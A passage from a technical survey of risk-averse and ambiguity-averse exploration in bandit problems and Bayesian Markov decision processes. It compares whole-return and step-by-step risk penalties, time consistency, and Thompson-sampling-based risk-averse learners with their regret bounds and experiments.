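Anderson had earlier tested other explanations in his doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2001). In one experiment, people tried unfamiliar options too little even though searching cost them nothing and every option was equally risky once its average was known. In another, he tested whether people gave too much weight to immediate payoffs. This did not seem to be the main reason, because their apparent bias towards the present changed over time, while the model assumes it is constant.

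A third experiment in the thesis found the same low indexes and high prices as the 2012 article. Anderson reports that neither ordinary risk aversion nor random error in people's choices fits these results. Ambiguity aversion doesn't fully fit them either, because it implies that people's errors should change with the mean and variance of the prior. Small changes in these had no effect, and the errors varied only with the number of rounds. Anderson concludes that ambiguity aversion is a likely cause, along with mental shortcuts people use because the planning problem is hard.

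Strong aversion can also lead people to turn information down. *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly* (Georgalos and Hey, 2019) describes a bet on the colour of a ball from a bag with an unknown share of red balls. Before betting, a person can wait and watch a noisy signal of that share. The paper cites a theoretical model by Epstein and Ji in which rejecting the chance to learn can be best, depending on how ambiguity-averse the person is. The last column of the manager's table shows a similar pattern. At λ = 2 she would refuse a forecast priced at 0.4, which a risk-neutral manager would buy.

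### How outside information affects trials

If a decision maker can learn from an outside source, she may become less willing to learn by acting. Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, gives the example of a diagnostician choosing between a conventional treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be fatal for some patients. She has an ordinary prior for the new treatment's average, but does not trust any single model of the noise in its results, so she plans for an unfavourable one.

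In a two-period example, the known option returns 1, and the new one returns either 0 or 2, plus noise whose average may be −0.5 or 0.5. In the last period, the worst case is an average of −0.5, so the decision maker chooses the new option only if 2p − 0.5 exceeds 1, where p is the probability that its return before noise is 2. She therefore needs p to be above 0.75, rather than above 0.5 as she would if the noise averaged zero.

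The worst case is less obvious in the first period. Noise with a low average reduces her current payoff, but it also makes a good result more convincing, because the noise is less likely to have caused it.

In the full model, which has no final period, Pourbabaee proves that the cutoff for trying the new option rises with ambiguity aversion. He then adds an expert who provides risky but unambiguous information about the new option, and finds that this raises the cutoff further. The expert is most valuable when the decision maker would otherwise choose the new option but lacks strong evidence for it. Similarly, the managers who run the pilot are those who would have only slightly preferred to use the process without it.

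A decision maker can therefore be more willing to seek information but less willing to try the new option. An observer who counted only how often she used it would conclude that she had little interest in learning.

### Index rules for cautious learners

The two-year index in the manager's table resembles the Gittins index but allows for risk aversion. Gittins's theorem does not cover such an index, so with several uncertain options, choosing the one with the highest index might not be optimal. For exponential utility, Denardo, Park and Rothblum proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Risk-Neutral Multiarmed Bandits* that a similar rule is still optimal.

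Exponential utility helps because it turns sums into products. If u(x) = −exp(−λx), then

u(x + y) = exp(−λx) u(y).

A payoff of x today multiplies the utility of all later payoffs by the same positive number, so past gains and losses do not affect how the decision maker ranks her remaining choices. Denardo and his co-authors assign each state of an option two numbers, a utility and a factor by which playing the option multiplies future utility. Both depend only on that option. The decision maker compares the options in pairs and plays one that no other option dominates.

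*The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2012) simplifies the method. Its model allows play to end at random instead of discounting later rewards, and in the risk-averse case it excludes options whose repeated play would give an expected utility of minus infinity.

These theorems establish the form of the best policy, but not whether greater risk aversion leads to more or fewer trials. The direction follows from the earlier argument about total reward. Because exponential utility applies to the total, greater aversion can only make an uncertain option less attractive relative to a sure one.

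*Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2022) extends the Gittins index to decision makers who do not trust a single probability model. It replaces the expected value with a nonlinear expectation, such as the lowest average reward across a set of plausible models or the entropic score. The nonlinear expectation makes the index cautious, while the freedom to stop gives the decision maker a reason to explore, as in the ordinary Gittins index.

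The manager's table shows the two effects in a simple case. At λ = 0.5, aversion reduces the value of one year's use from 1 to 0.13. The option to stop after a year raises it to 0.32, an exploration bonus of 0.19. The bonus is 0.67 for the risk-neutral manager and almost nothing at λ = 2. Greater aversion therefore increases the penalty and reduces the bonus. The bonus shrinks because it comes from good outcomes, to which a very cautious manager gives little weight.

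With several options, planning is more complicated because what the decision maker knows at each stage depends on which ones she has played. Cohen and Treetanthiploet prove that if the options are independent, choosing by the index is optimal under a somewhat relaxed definition of optimality.

### The shape of the utility function

*Repeated Gambles, Learning, and Risk Aversion* (1992) finds that when a decision maker faces repeated gambles and expects to learn, some standard, seemingly reasonable risk-averse utility functions lead to highly risk-taking behaviour in the first decision.

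For example, suppose a coin lands either always heads or always tails, and a gambler considers the two equally likely. Before each of six tosses, she can bet any share of her wealth on heads at even odds, and she sees the result whether or not she bets. The first bet is fair, so any risk-averse gambler would stake nothing if it were the only one.

But if the first toss is heads, she can safely double her wealth on each of the other five. With a utility of √w for final wealth w, she should stake 94 percent of her wealth on the first toss. With a utility of log w, which is more risk-averse, she should stake nothing.

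After heads, every dollar she holds will grow to 32 dollars. With square-root utility, this makes an extra dollar after heads about 5.7 times as valuable as it would be without further bets, so she bets heavily on heads. With log utility, the later growth adds the same amount to her utility whatever her wealth, so it gives her no reason to bet earlier. She learns nothing from the large stake, since she would see the toss anyway, but someone who watched only the first bet might think she enjoys risk.

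Whether aversion to uncertainty makes the doctor try the new drug more or less often therefore depends on her alternatives. If the current drug is predictable and she can learn about the new one only by prescribing it, greater aversion leads to fewer trials, as long as she cares about the total result of the treatment. If she instead valued each small improvement separately, as in Novák and Willems's model, greater aversion could lead to more trials. If the manufacturer is about to withdraw the current drug, the patient will soon depend on an uncertain replacement, so a short trial now may protect him from a long course of the wrong one. If a blood test could predict his response, a moderately cautious doctor might pay more for the test than a risk-neutral one, and be slower to prescribe the drug without it.

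## Applying the penalty once or at every step

A doctor who dislikes uncertainty about a treatment's total result can apply a penalty once, to the total, before the first prescription. She can instead apply it every month to the results still to come. If only one decision remains, the two methods give the same score. Over several months, they can give very different scores and lead to different first prescriptions.

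### Two unknowns met in turn

Suppose a project has two stages, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. The manager learns the value of the first stage before the second begins, but has no choices to make. She uses the worst-tail average with q = 0.5.

The total is 2 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/4. The worst half of the outcomes consists of the −2 and half of the zeros, so a whole-return penalty gives a score of −1.

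With a step-by-step penalty, the manager works backwards from the second stage, which scores −1 on its own whatever happened in the first. At the start, the project is therefore worth either 1 − 1 = 0 or −1 − 1 = −2, depending on the first stage, and the worst half of these outcomes is −2.

Under the whole-return penalty, good luck in one stage can offset bad luck in the other. The step-by-step penalty counts bad luck in both stages, although this has a probability of only 1/4. With ten stages, the whole-return score is −2.5 and the step-by-step score is −10. With a hundred, they are −8 and −100, because the magnitude of the whole-return score grows roughly with the square root of the number of stages, while that of the step-by-step score grows in proportion to it.

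The step-by-step score also depends on when the manager learns the results. If she learned both at the end, the score would be −1, the same as the whole-return score. Seeing the first result early lowers it to −2, although she cannot act on it and the distribution of the total is the same. She would accept a return up to 1 lower to avoid reading an interim report. A step-by-step penalty can therefore make gradual learning unattractive in itself, so that early information is worthwhile only if it improves later decisions enough to offset the lower score.

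The entropic score is an exception if it covers all the variability of total reward and the manager does not discount. Applying the penalty once or at every step then gives the same number, because exponential utility turns sums into products. With discounting, the two results differ. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) shows that the whole-return score can still be calculated step by step, but only if the risk aversion applied t periods ahead is λγᵗ, since discounting shrinks the amounts at stake. With γ = 0.9, aversion ten periods ahead is about a third of its initial level. A step-by-step penalty with a constant λ is more conservative.

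### When a plan stops looking best

A decision rule is time-consistent if the plan that is best under it today remains best later, whatever happens in between. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which a penalty on the whole return is not time-consistent.

A decision maker with q = 0.1 scores each plan by its average payoff in the worst tenth of cases. She receives 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise she chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the worst tenth of cases are exactly those in which she reaches this choice. A plan to take the sure 0 therefore scores 0, and a plan to gamble scores 0.7, the gamble's average payoff, so she plans to gamble. If she then reaches the choice and applies q = 0.1 again, the gamble scores −2, its payoff in the worst tenth of cases, and she takes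 the sure 0 instead of gambling as planned.

Whatever situation she faces tomorrow, she will then rate the sure 0 at least as highly as the gamble, yet today she rates it lower. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes such reversals as a general problem with reapplying one risk measure to all remaining costs, and says this approach is prevalent among practitioners.

Gagne and Dayan consider two remedies. The first is to commit to the original plan, which requires changing the tail share along the way. When the decision maker reaches the second choice, she is already in the worst tenth of her original outcomes, so she should care about all the remaining possibilities. Her tail share rises from 0.1 to 1, so she gambles as planned. If she had received the 2, her tail share would have fallen to 0. Across the possible results, the new tail shares average to the old one: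 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

The second remedy is to apply the penalty at every step, with q = 0.1. The second choice is then worth 0, so the whole problem is also worth 0, and she plans from the start to take the sure amount. She never changes her mind, but her expected reward is 0.07 lower than with the gamble, and her whole-return score is 0.7 lower. Consistency alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer this penalty.

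In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) point out that whether a plan is consistent depends on which risk measures the decision maker uses later. They show that if no other policy uniformly beats a given policy, one can construct later measures that make it consistent. But if the later measures must be coherent and depend only on the distribution of the outcome, the whole-return and step-by-step scores can match in general only for the mean and the worst case. Even a worst-case planner can change her mind. If the worst outcome lies on one branch, her score today does not depend on her plans for the others, so a careless plan for those branches can count as optimal until she reaches one of them.

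### Why a step-by-step penalty gives a Bellman equation

A Bellman equation works because the decision maker can find the best choice in each later situation first and use its value when choosing today. A step-by-step penalty with a monotone measure permits this because raising the score of any later situation can never lower today's score, so she can optimise each one separately. Under a whole-return penalty, the best choice in a later situation can depend on how she got there, as in Gagne and Dayan's example.

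Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem when the transition probabilities are unknown. They average over outcome noise within each possible model, then apply one risk measure across the models. If the true probabilities never change, the worst case and the best case are the only monotone measures based solely on the distribution of the reward that always allow a Bellman equation using only the physical state.

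Even using the mean at every step can give the wrong value, as one of their examples shows. A process gives a reward of 1 each period and continues with an unknown probability X, which is uniform between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, its expected value is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. A Bellman equation that uses the average continuation probability of 1/2 every time gives 4/3, or about 1.333. The values differ because continuing is evidence that X is high. After the process continues once, the expected value of X rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the physical state is the same.

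Adding the posterior to the state solves this problem for the risk-neutral policy, but a tail average of the whole return also needs a record of past luck. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes earlier work that keeps this record by adding the current tail share to the state. In a learning problem, the state then consists of the physical situation, the posterior and the tail share. This makes the problem larger, but the penalty remains easy to explain because it refers to the worst fraction q of total results. Benyamine and colleagues note that step-by-step measures avoid the larger state but are harder to interpret.

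### The Bayesian risk Markov decision process

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) combines a step-by-step penalty with Bayesian learning. Their model penalises only posterior uncertainty and averages over outcome noise. One of their examples is a warehouse manager who decides each period how much stock to order.

The model has a physical state s, such as the current stock, and an action a, such as the order size. A random input ξ, here customer demand, comes from a distribution f(ξ; θ) with an unknown parameter θ. The manager knows how stock, order and demand determine the next stock s′ and the period's cost C. She also has a prior b₀ for θ, a fixed number of periods and a risk measure ρ. For costs, the tail average is the mean of the highest fraction q of values. Lin and colleagues write it with a confidence level α, where q = 1 − α.

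After seeing demand ξₜ, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

bₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ bₜ(θ) f(ξₜ; θ).

If demand has a Poisson distribution and her prior for its mean is a gamma distribution, two numbers describe her belief. When she observes demand, she adds the amount to the first number and 1 to the second. Her estimate of the mean is the first number divided by the second. If the numbers start at 20 and 2, her estimate is 10. If demand is then 16, they become 36 and 3, and her estimate rises to 12.

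With two decisions and a final cost C₂, the objective is to minimise

ρ_b₀ E_θ[ C₀ + ρ_b₁ E_θ[ C₁ + C₂ ] ].

Reading from the inside, the manager first calculates the expected later cost for each possible θ. She then applies the risk measure to those expected costs, using the belief b₁ that she will hold after the first period. She adds the first period's cost, averages over first-period demand for each θ, and applies the risk measure again under b₀. For any number of periods, this gives

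Vₜ(s, b) = min over a of ρ_b E_θ[ Cₜ(s, a, ξ) + Vₜ₊₁(s′, b′) ],

where b′ is the updated belief. If ρ is the mean, this is the risk-neutral Bellman equation, written for costs.

The tail average complicates the calculation, but Lin and colleagues simplify it by using the identity

tail average of X = min over u of { u + E[max(X − u, 0)]/q }.

For a fixed threshold u, the right-hand side contains only an ordinary expectation. They approximate the value function for a given set of thresholds, one per period, and then search for the best thresholds.

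The paper compares the nested cost with that of a version that applies ρ only once. A tail average of costs is never below their mean, so replacing the later tail average with an ordinary expectation over the updated posterior cannot raise the result, and the nested cost is at least as high. The sentence after the derivation states the reverse, that applying ρ once always gives the higher cost, and presents this as a benefit of nesting. The inequality also compares two pessimistic valuations, so it does not establish which policy would have lower costs in practice.

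In the model, unlike in the doctor's problem, the manager's action does not appear in the updating rule, so she sees the same demand data whatever she orders. The penalty can make her orders cautious, but it cannot stop her from learning, whereas in the bandit examples it did. When a real shop sells out, the manager sees only sales, so a larger order could teach her more about demand.

### Compounded pessimism and early choices

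A step-by-step penalty can give a very unlikely event great influence on the first decision. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that three more unlucky moves after the second choice, each with probability 0.1, lead to an outcome of −5. The chance of this outcome is 1 in 1,000 from the second choice but 1 in 10,000 from the start, because the second choice arises only one time in ten.

With q = 0.1 and the penalty applied at every step, the worst tenth at the last move is −5. The worst tenth at the move before it is then also −5, and so on back to the start, so the decision maker prefers a sure loss of 4 at the outset to the otherwise safe plan. If the penalty is applied once to the whole return, the remote outcome lowers the plan's score only from 0 to −0.005.

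The effect is much smaller when the decision maker keeps learning about a single unknown. Suppose she has to commit for ten periods to the new option, which has a posterior mean of 1.2, a prior standard deviation of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. As in Lin and colleagues' model, she averages over noise and penalises only uncertainty about θ, by k standard deviations. The penalty is 10k if she applies it once to the whole return. It is about 13.9k if she applies it at every step, because each time she penalises the uncertainty in both the current reward and the estimates that will follow from it. If the alternative is a known option worth 10 in total, she commits when k is below 0.20 with the single penalty, and below about 0.14 with the step-by-step one.

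In this example, the step-by-step penalty stays below 1.86 times the whole-return penalty however long the commitment, because the posterior narrows as she learns. If she instead faced ten separate unknowns one after another, the whole-return penalty would be 3.2k and the step-by-step penalty 10k, and the ratio would keep growing with more unknowns. Both penalties are 10k if the new option's payoffs have no noise, so that she learns everything in the first period, or if they are so noisy that she learns nothing. Between these extremes, gradual learning raises the step-by-step penalty, as it did for the manager who saw an interim report.

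When the penalty applies to the whole return, the agent's behaviour depends on how lucky it has been so far. Gagne and Dayan simulate an agent that starts in the top left corner of a grid. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left loses 2, and falling off the bottom loses 15. Each move can slip downwards, and moves to the right are twice as likely to slip.

At q = 0.18, an agent that commits to a whole-return penalty heads right from every square, including those in the bottom row. An agent that reapplies the whole-return penalty with the same q also sets out to the right, but turns back if it slips. An agent with a step-by-step penalty leaves on the left immediately.

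The first agent would also turn left if it started in the bottom row. But if it slips there from the top, the slip already puts it among its worst outcomes. This raises its tail share, so it gives more weight to the chance of recovery. Two agents on the same square, with the same beliefs about what lies ahead, can therefore act differently if one started there and the other slipped there.

### The balloon task

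A step-by-step penalty does not always lead to more caution. Psychologists use the Balloon Analogue Risk Task to measure attitudes to risk. Each pump of a virtual balloon earns the player a little money. They can stop at any time and keep the money, but if the balloon bursts, they lose everything earned on it.

In *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) study a simple version of the task with a constant chance of bursting and at most eight pumps. When the person knows this chance, applying the tail average to the whole return leads to fewer pumps than applying it at each step, at any given q below 1.

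Suppose each pump earns 1 and has a 10 percent chance of bursting the balloon. With q = 0.5, different plans score as follows.

| Planned pumps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.90 | 1.62 | 2.19 | 2.62 | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Whole-return score | 0.80 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Step-by-step score | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.57 |

The whole-return penalty favours stopping after three pumps, and the step-by-step penalty favours four or five. Sui and colleagues explain that a person who is still pumping can only have had good luck so far. Under the whole-return penalty, each pump the balloon survives moves her further from her worst outcomes, so her tail share falls. In the example, it falls from 0.50 to 0.44, 0.38 and 0.31 over three pumps, and she becomes more cautious each time. Under the step-by-step penalty, it stays at 0.5. In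 the grid, slipping downwards was bad luck, which raised the tail share and made the agent bolder.

The same mechanism can apply to a treatment that a doctor can stop at any time but that might cause permanent harm. If she commits to a whole-return penalty, each month without harm gives her more to protect and lowers her tail share, apart from any effect of what she learns about the drug.

Sui and colleagues also simulate five identical balloons in a row with an unknown chance of bursting. The person chooses the number of pumps before each balloon and updates her belief afterwards. To measure the value of exploration, they compare an uncertain prior with a sharper one that has the same mean. They find that this value depends on the prior and the tail share together. However, they calculate it only for the whole-return penalty and leave the effect of a step-by-step penalty on exploration to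 later work.

In another version, Sui, Dayan and Lloyd's *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* simulates an agent that learns the balloon's maximum capacity. The agent generally approaches the best policy for its level of risk aversion, but more slowly if it is more risk-averse. The simulation treats every balloon as if it were the last, so the agent never pumps further just to learn.

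Behaviour alone may not show whether caution comes from the risk measure or from a pessimistic prior. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* models mice that explore in short bouts and risk detection, using a tail average applied at every step. A lower tail share leads to shorter, more cautious bouts, but so does a more pessimistic prior about the danger, and the data could not distinguish the two.

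### Separate measures for noise and for the posterior

Lin and colleagues average over outcome noise, which may not suit a decision maker who also dislikes variable results. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ma, Chen and Xu, 2024) extends the model with two risk measures. At each step, an inner measure scores the noisy outcome for each possible θ, and an outer measure then scores the spread of those results under the posterior. Several familiar models are special cases.

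| Outer measure, on the posterior | Inner measure, on outcome noise | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | Risk-neutral Bayesian policy |
| Tail average | Mean | Lin and colleagues' model with a tail average |
| Worst case | Mean | Robust planning for the worst plausible θ |
| None needed, because θ is known | Any | Ordinary risk-averse planning |

Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use an example to explain the reason for two measures. A policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 percent but does not know the income distribution. If she combines both kinds of uncertainty in one measure, she averages the lowest 5 percent of incomes under her overall beliefs. With two measures, she can calculate the average income of the poorest 5 percent under each plausible distribution, then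 average the lowest half of those results. This lets her set her concern for the poor (5 percent) separately from her caution about the data (50 percent).

Penalising the two kinds of uncertainty separately also affects when a learner accepts an uncertain option. In the earlier example with two equally noisy options, a learner who subtracts half the standard deviation of the combined uncertainty accepts the new option after one outside observation. If she subtracts half a standard deviation for each kind of uncertainty separately, she waits for six observations, because the noise lowers both scores by 0.5 and cancels out. Separate penalties also lower the new option's starting score from 0.49 to 0.2.

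In Ma and colleagues' model, the posterior is part of the state, and the plan accounts for how it will change. Han and colleagues use the same distribution over models at every step of a plan, then update it with new data and plan again. Their decision maker learns from experience, but she doesn't consider what she will learn from an action when choosing it.

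## How the penalty fades as data accumulate

A decision maker who never changes her tail share still becomes less cautious as she learns. Her penalty is k posterior standard deviations, with k fixed. For an option she keeps observing, the standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so quadrupling the data roughly halves the penalty. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis point out that risk-averse and risk-neutral policies coincide once the posterior is concentrated on the true model, but may behave very differently before then.

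### How fast the penalised value approaches the true value

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, by Yuhao Wang and Enlu Zhou, gives the rate for a Markov decision process with unknown transition probabilities. Like Lin and colleagues, Wang and Zhou average over outcome noise and apply a tail average to posterior uncertainty at every step. They fix a policy and compare its penalised value Ṽ with its true value V after N observed transitions. As N grows,

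√N (I − γP)(Ṽ − V) → a normal distribution with mean −γkσ and standard deviation γσ in each state.

Here I is the identity matrix and P is the matrix of true transition probabilities under the policy. For each state, σ² is the variance of the next state's value divided by the share of the data that comes from that state. The penalty strength k depends on the tail share q in the same way as for a normal posterior.

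Multiplying by I − γP isolates the error that arises in a single step. On average, this error lowers the value by γkσ/√N, which shrinks as data accumulate and grows as the tail share q gets smaller. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, each with a true probability of one half. At q = 0.2, the one-step penalty before discounting is about 0.7 after 100 observations and about 0.07 after 10,000. The total shortfall is larger because the penalty recurs at every later step. If γ = 0.9 and the one-step shortfall is the same in every state, the total is ten times the one-step shortfall.

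The penalised value is too low on average, but an unusually favourable sample can outweigh the penalty and make it too high. For the one-step error in a given state, this happens about 21 percent of the time at q = 0.5 and 8 percent at q = 0.2.

### When the data stop arriving

The theorem assumes that the action the policy takes in each state keeps receiving a positive share of the data. It also assumes independent samples, but *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) proves a similar result for data from a single run of the policy. Both results apply to a policy that someone is following, so they don't cover actions that a cautious learner avoids.

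Suppose a decision maker has seen a familiar option 100 times and an unfamiliar one 4 times. Each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, and her prior carries almost no weight. The posterior means are 1.0 and 1.5, and she uses q = 0.2, so k = 1.4. The familiar option scores 1.0 − 0.14 = 0.86 and the unfamiliar one 1.5 − 0.70 = 0.80, so she chooses the familiar option. After she has chosen it 9,900 more times with the same average result, it scores 0.986 and the unfamiliar one still scores 0.80. The penalty has shrunk only for the option she was already using, even though she has almost a hundred times as much data overall.

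Sentenac and colleagues study a bandit learner that always picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound. They show that if its past data contain 100 observations of the least-observed option, its worst-case expected regret after T rounds is at least 0.015T. So its loss per round need not fall, however long it plays.

### Scoring actions by random draws

Wang and Zhou avoid this lock-in by adding randomness to the scores. Their method builds on Thompson sampling, which draws a value for each option's average reward from its posterior and chooses the option with the highest draw. Uncertain options sometimes get the highest draw, so the learner still tries them. As the posteriors narrow, the draws settle near the true averages and the learner rarely tries inferior options.

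The risk-averse version for bandits repeats four steps:

1. Draw n values of each option's average reward from the current posterior.
2. Score each option by the tail average of its n draws.
3. Choose the option with the highest score.
4. Observe the reward and update the posterior for that option.

In a Markov decision process, the learner draws n complete models of the world from the posterior and solves a Bellman equation that takes the tail average across them. It follows the resulting policy for a fixed number of steps, then updates the posterior and draws again. Because the learner plans as if the posterior were fixed, it puts no value on gaining information, and all its exploration comes from the random draws.

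Wang and Zhou set n to 1/q, rounded up. Each draw lands in the tail with probability q, so a narrower tail needs more draws, and 1/q draws put one there on average. When 1/q is a whole number, the tail average of the n draws is the lowest draw, so an option is chosen over a known alternative only if all n of its draws are better.

In the earlier example, a known option pays 1 and a new one has a posterior mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.

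| Tail share q | Draws n | Exact penalised score | Chance of choosing the new option | Average wait for the first trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 58% | 1.7 rounds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 34% | 3 rounds |
| 0.2 | 5 | −0.20 | 6.5% | 15 rounds |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.55 | 0.4% | 235 rounds |
| 0.01 | 100 | −1.47 | about 2 in 10²⁴ | longer than any real problem lasts |

With q at 0.5 or below, the exact rule never tries the new option. The random version eventually does, although at q = 0.01 the difference is only theoretical. Taking more draws at the same q would bring back the lock-in. With 500 draws at q = 0.2, for example, the score would be the average of the lowest 100, which would nearly always be close to −0.20. A small n keeps the learner exploring because it makes the estimate of the tail average noisy. It also makes the learner slightly less pessimistic than the exact rule at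 the same q, since the lowest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.40 for the exact tail average.

At q = 1 the method takes one draw and is Thompson sampling, which Wang and Zhou treat as the risk-neutral case. Thompson sampling differs from the risk-neutral Bayesian policy, which calculates the value of a trial. In the doctor's example, the new drug has a 42 percent chance of being better than the present one, but its mean is 2 units lower. Under Thompson sampling, the doctor would prescribe it with 42 percent probability even in the patient's last month, when the result could no longer help anyone. A risk-averse version that beats Thompson sampling may do so partly because it wastes fewer rounds on trials like this.

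### What the regret bounds guarantee

Wang and Zhou prove their bandit results for a learner that receives numerical features of each case, such as a patient's age and weight, before it chooses. They measure its regret in two ways.

Penalised regret compares the tail average of the chosen option with the highest tail average available under the current posterior. For q of 0.5 or less, Wang and Zhou prove that its expected total after T rounds grows no faster than about √T log T, with a factor that scales as 1/q. But a learner that always follows the exact penalised rule has no penalised regret even if it never discovers the better option, so a low value shows only that the learner is pursuing its cautious objective.

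Ordinary regret compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. Its bound grows as √T (log T)^1.5, the same rate as an earlier bound for Thompson sampling. The average loss per round therefore tends to zero, which rules out permanent lock-in. To prove this, Wang and Zhou have to draw from a distribution wider than the posterior, with a width that increases slowly over time. The bound also contains the factor (4√π e)^(1 + 1/q), which grows exponentially in 1/q, much as the wait for a first trial does in the table. The factor is about 370 at q = 1 and about 51 million at q = 0.2.

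Neither result limits early losses much. A bound of √T over a million rounds would allow the largest possible loss in each of the first thousand, and the actual bounds are much weaker because of their constants. With three features, ten options, q = 0.2, rewards between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the bound on penalised regret exceeds the number of rounds until about round 90,000. Before then it guarantees nothing, because a learner cannot lose more than 1 per round.

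Wang and Zhou have no regret bound for their main algorithm in Markov decision processes, but they prove one for a variant that adds an exploration bonus to each action's score. For a problem with 16 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.8, their formula gives an untried action a bonus of about 600, although no policy can be worth more than 5 when rewards are at most 1. In a later paper, Song and colleagues, who include Wang and Zhou, acknowledge that the bonus may remove the early caution the penalty was meant to provide.

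### Experiments with a bandit and a frozen lake

The bandit experiment has ten options, three random features per case and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Wang and Zhou average the results over 200 runs. The bound on ordinary regret, which provides the guarantee for true reward, requires widened draws. In this experiment, the versions with widened draws explore far too much and do much worse than the versions that draw from the posterior itself.

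With ordinary draws, the learners with q = 0.5 and q = 0.2 have lower regret than Thompson sampling. The learner with q = 0.1 has the lowest regret of all after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. Strong caution reduces regret while data are scarce, but it also slows learning, which eventually adds more regret than the caution prevented.

In the other experiment, an agent crosses a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid with four holes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner and then restarts at a random square. Half of its moves slip sideways. If it falls into a hole, each attempt to climb out succeeds with a probability that ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 across the tests. The agent doesn't know this probability or how often it will slip. It replans every ten steps. Wang and Zhou average the results over 500 runs for each setting.

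The agents with q = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 all have lower regret than Thompson sampling. The best of the four tail shares tested depends on how hard it is to escape a hole.

| Chance of escaping a hole per attempt | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tail share | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If escape is difficult, an agent that avoids holes from the start saves a lot of time. If escape is easy, a route past a hole may be shorter, and only an agent that has fallen in can learn how easy it is to get out. The user has to choose q before knowing how difficult escape is. Stronger caution also takes more computing time. A run took about 10 seconds with Thompson sampling, 34 seconds at q = 0.1 and 253 seconds at q = 0.01.

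Wang and Zhou also use the lake to check their theorem. The scaled errors approach the predicted normal distribution as the data increase from 10,000 to a million transitions. The agent collected these data by following the truly optimal policy, which guarantees that the assumption about continuing data holds. The experiment therefore does not test what happens when a cautious agent chooses its own data.

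### Solving a two-layer problem again at each stage

Han and colleagues also let the penalty fade as the posterior narrows, but they add exploration separately. At each stage, their learner solves the two-layer problem again, with separate penalties for outcome noise and posterior uncertainty, but with a small probability ε it takes a random action instead.

If ε stays above a fixed positive level and every state is reachable from every other, the posterior converges to the truth. The penalty on posterior uncertainty then disappears, while the penalty on outcome noise remains. Han and colleagues prove that the learner's estimated values come as close to the optimal ones as its numerical tolerance allows. But the learner keeps taking random actions after it has nothing left to learn. Because these actions ignore the posterior, the learner is as likely to repeat a known mistake as to try something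 promising. A learner that chooses actions using posterior draws rarely selects an option that the data have shown to be bad.

Han and colleagues test the method on a betting game and an inventory problem, with 50 runs of 2,000 steps each. In each round of the game, ten biased coins are tossed, and the agent bets on whether the number of heads will rise or fall, or does not bet. Scoring posterior uncertainty by a tail average with q = 0.6 instead of the mean makes no noticeable difference to the final policy or the speed of learning. But when the coins' bias is changed after training, the tail average gives lower costs in the worst of the changed games.

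The tail average did less well in the application to real prices. Two agents hedged a one-year option on each of two Chinese stock indices and updated their beliefs every month. Both lost less than they would have by hedging with a standard formula, but the agent that used a tail average over the posterior lost more than the agent that used the mean.

| Loss in yuan | CSI 300 option | SSE 50 option |
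|---|---|---|
| Tail average over the posterior | 401 | 190 |
| Mean over the posterior | 96 | 99 |
| Standard hedging formula | 455 | 253 |

Two options over almost the same year are too few to show which agent is better in general. We should expect risk-averse agents to lose more in some periods in return for protection in others.

### Changing the penalty strength over time

The methods above keep the same attitude to risk as the posterior changes. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis suggested in 2019 that an agent could also change its risk parameter over time, particularly if it expects its uncertainty to be resolved later. Song and colleagues have since developed a full schedule for changing this parameter.

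They score each action by a quantile of the posterior, so a level below the median acts as a penalty and a level above it as a bonus. In episode j, the level for a given action in a given state is

1 − δ × r × log(2j)/√j,

or a chosen minimum if that is higher. Here r is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state, divided by the average over all states and actions, and δ sets how strongly the schedule responds. With δ = 1 and a minimum at the 20th percentile, the formula gives these percentiles:

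| Episode | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried a quarter as often as average | 76th | 87th | 94th | 98th |
| Tried as often as average | 20th | 47th | 76th | 90th |
| Tried four times as often as average | 20th | 20th | 20th | 60th |

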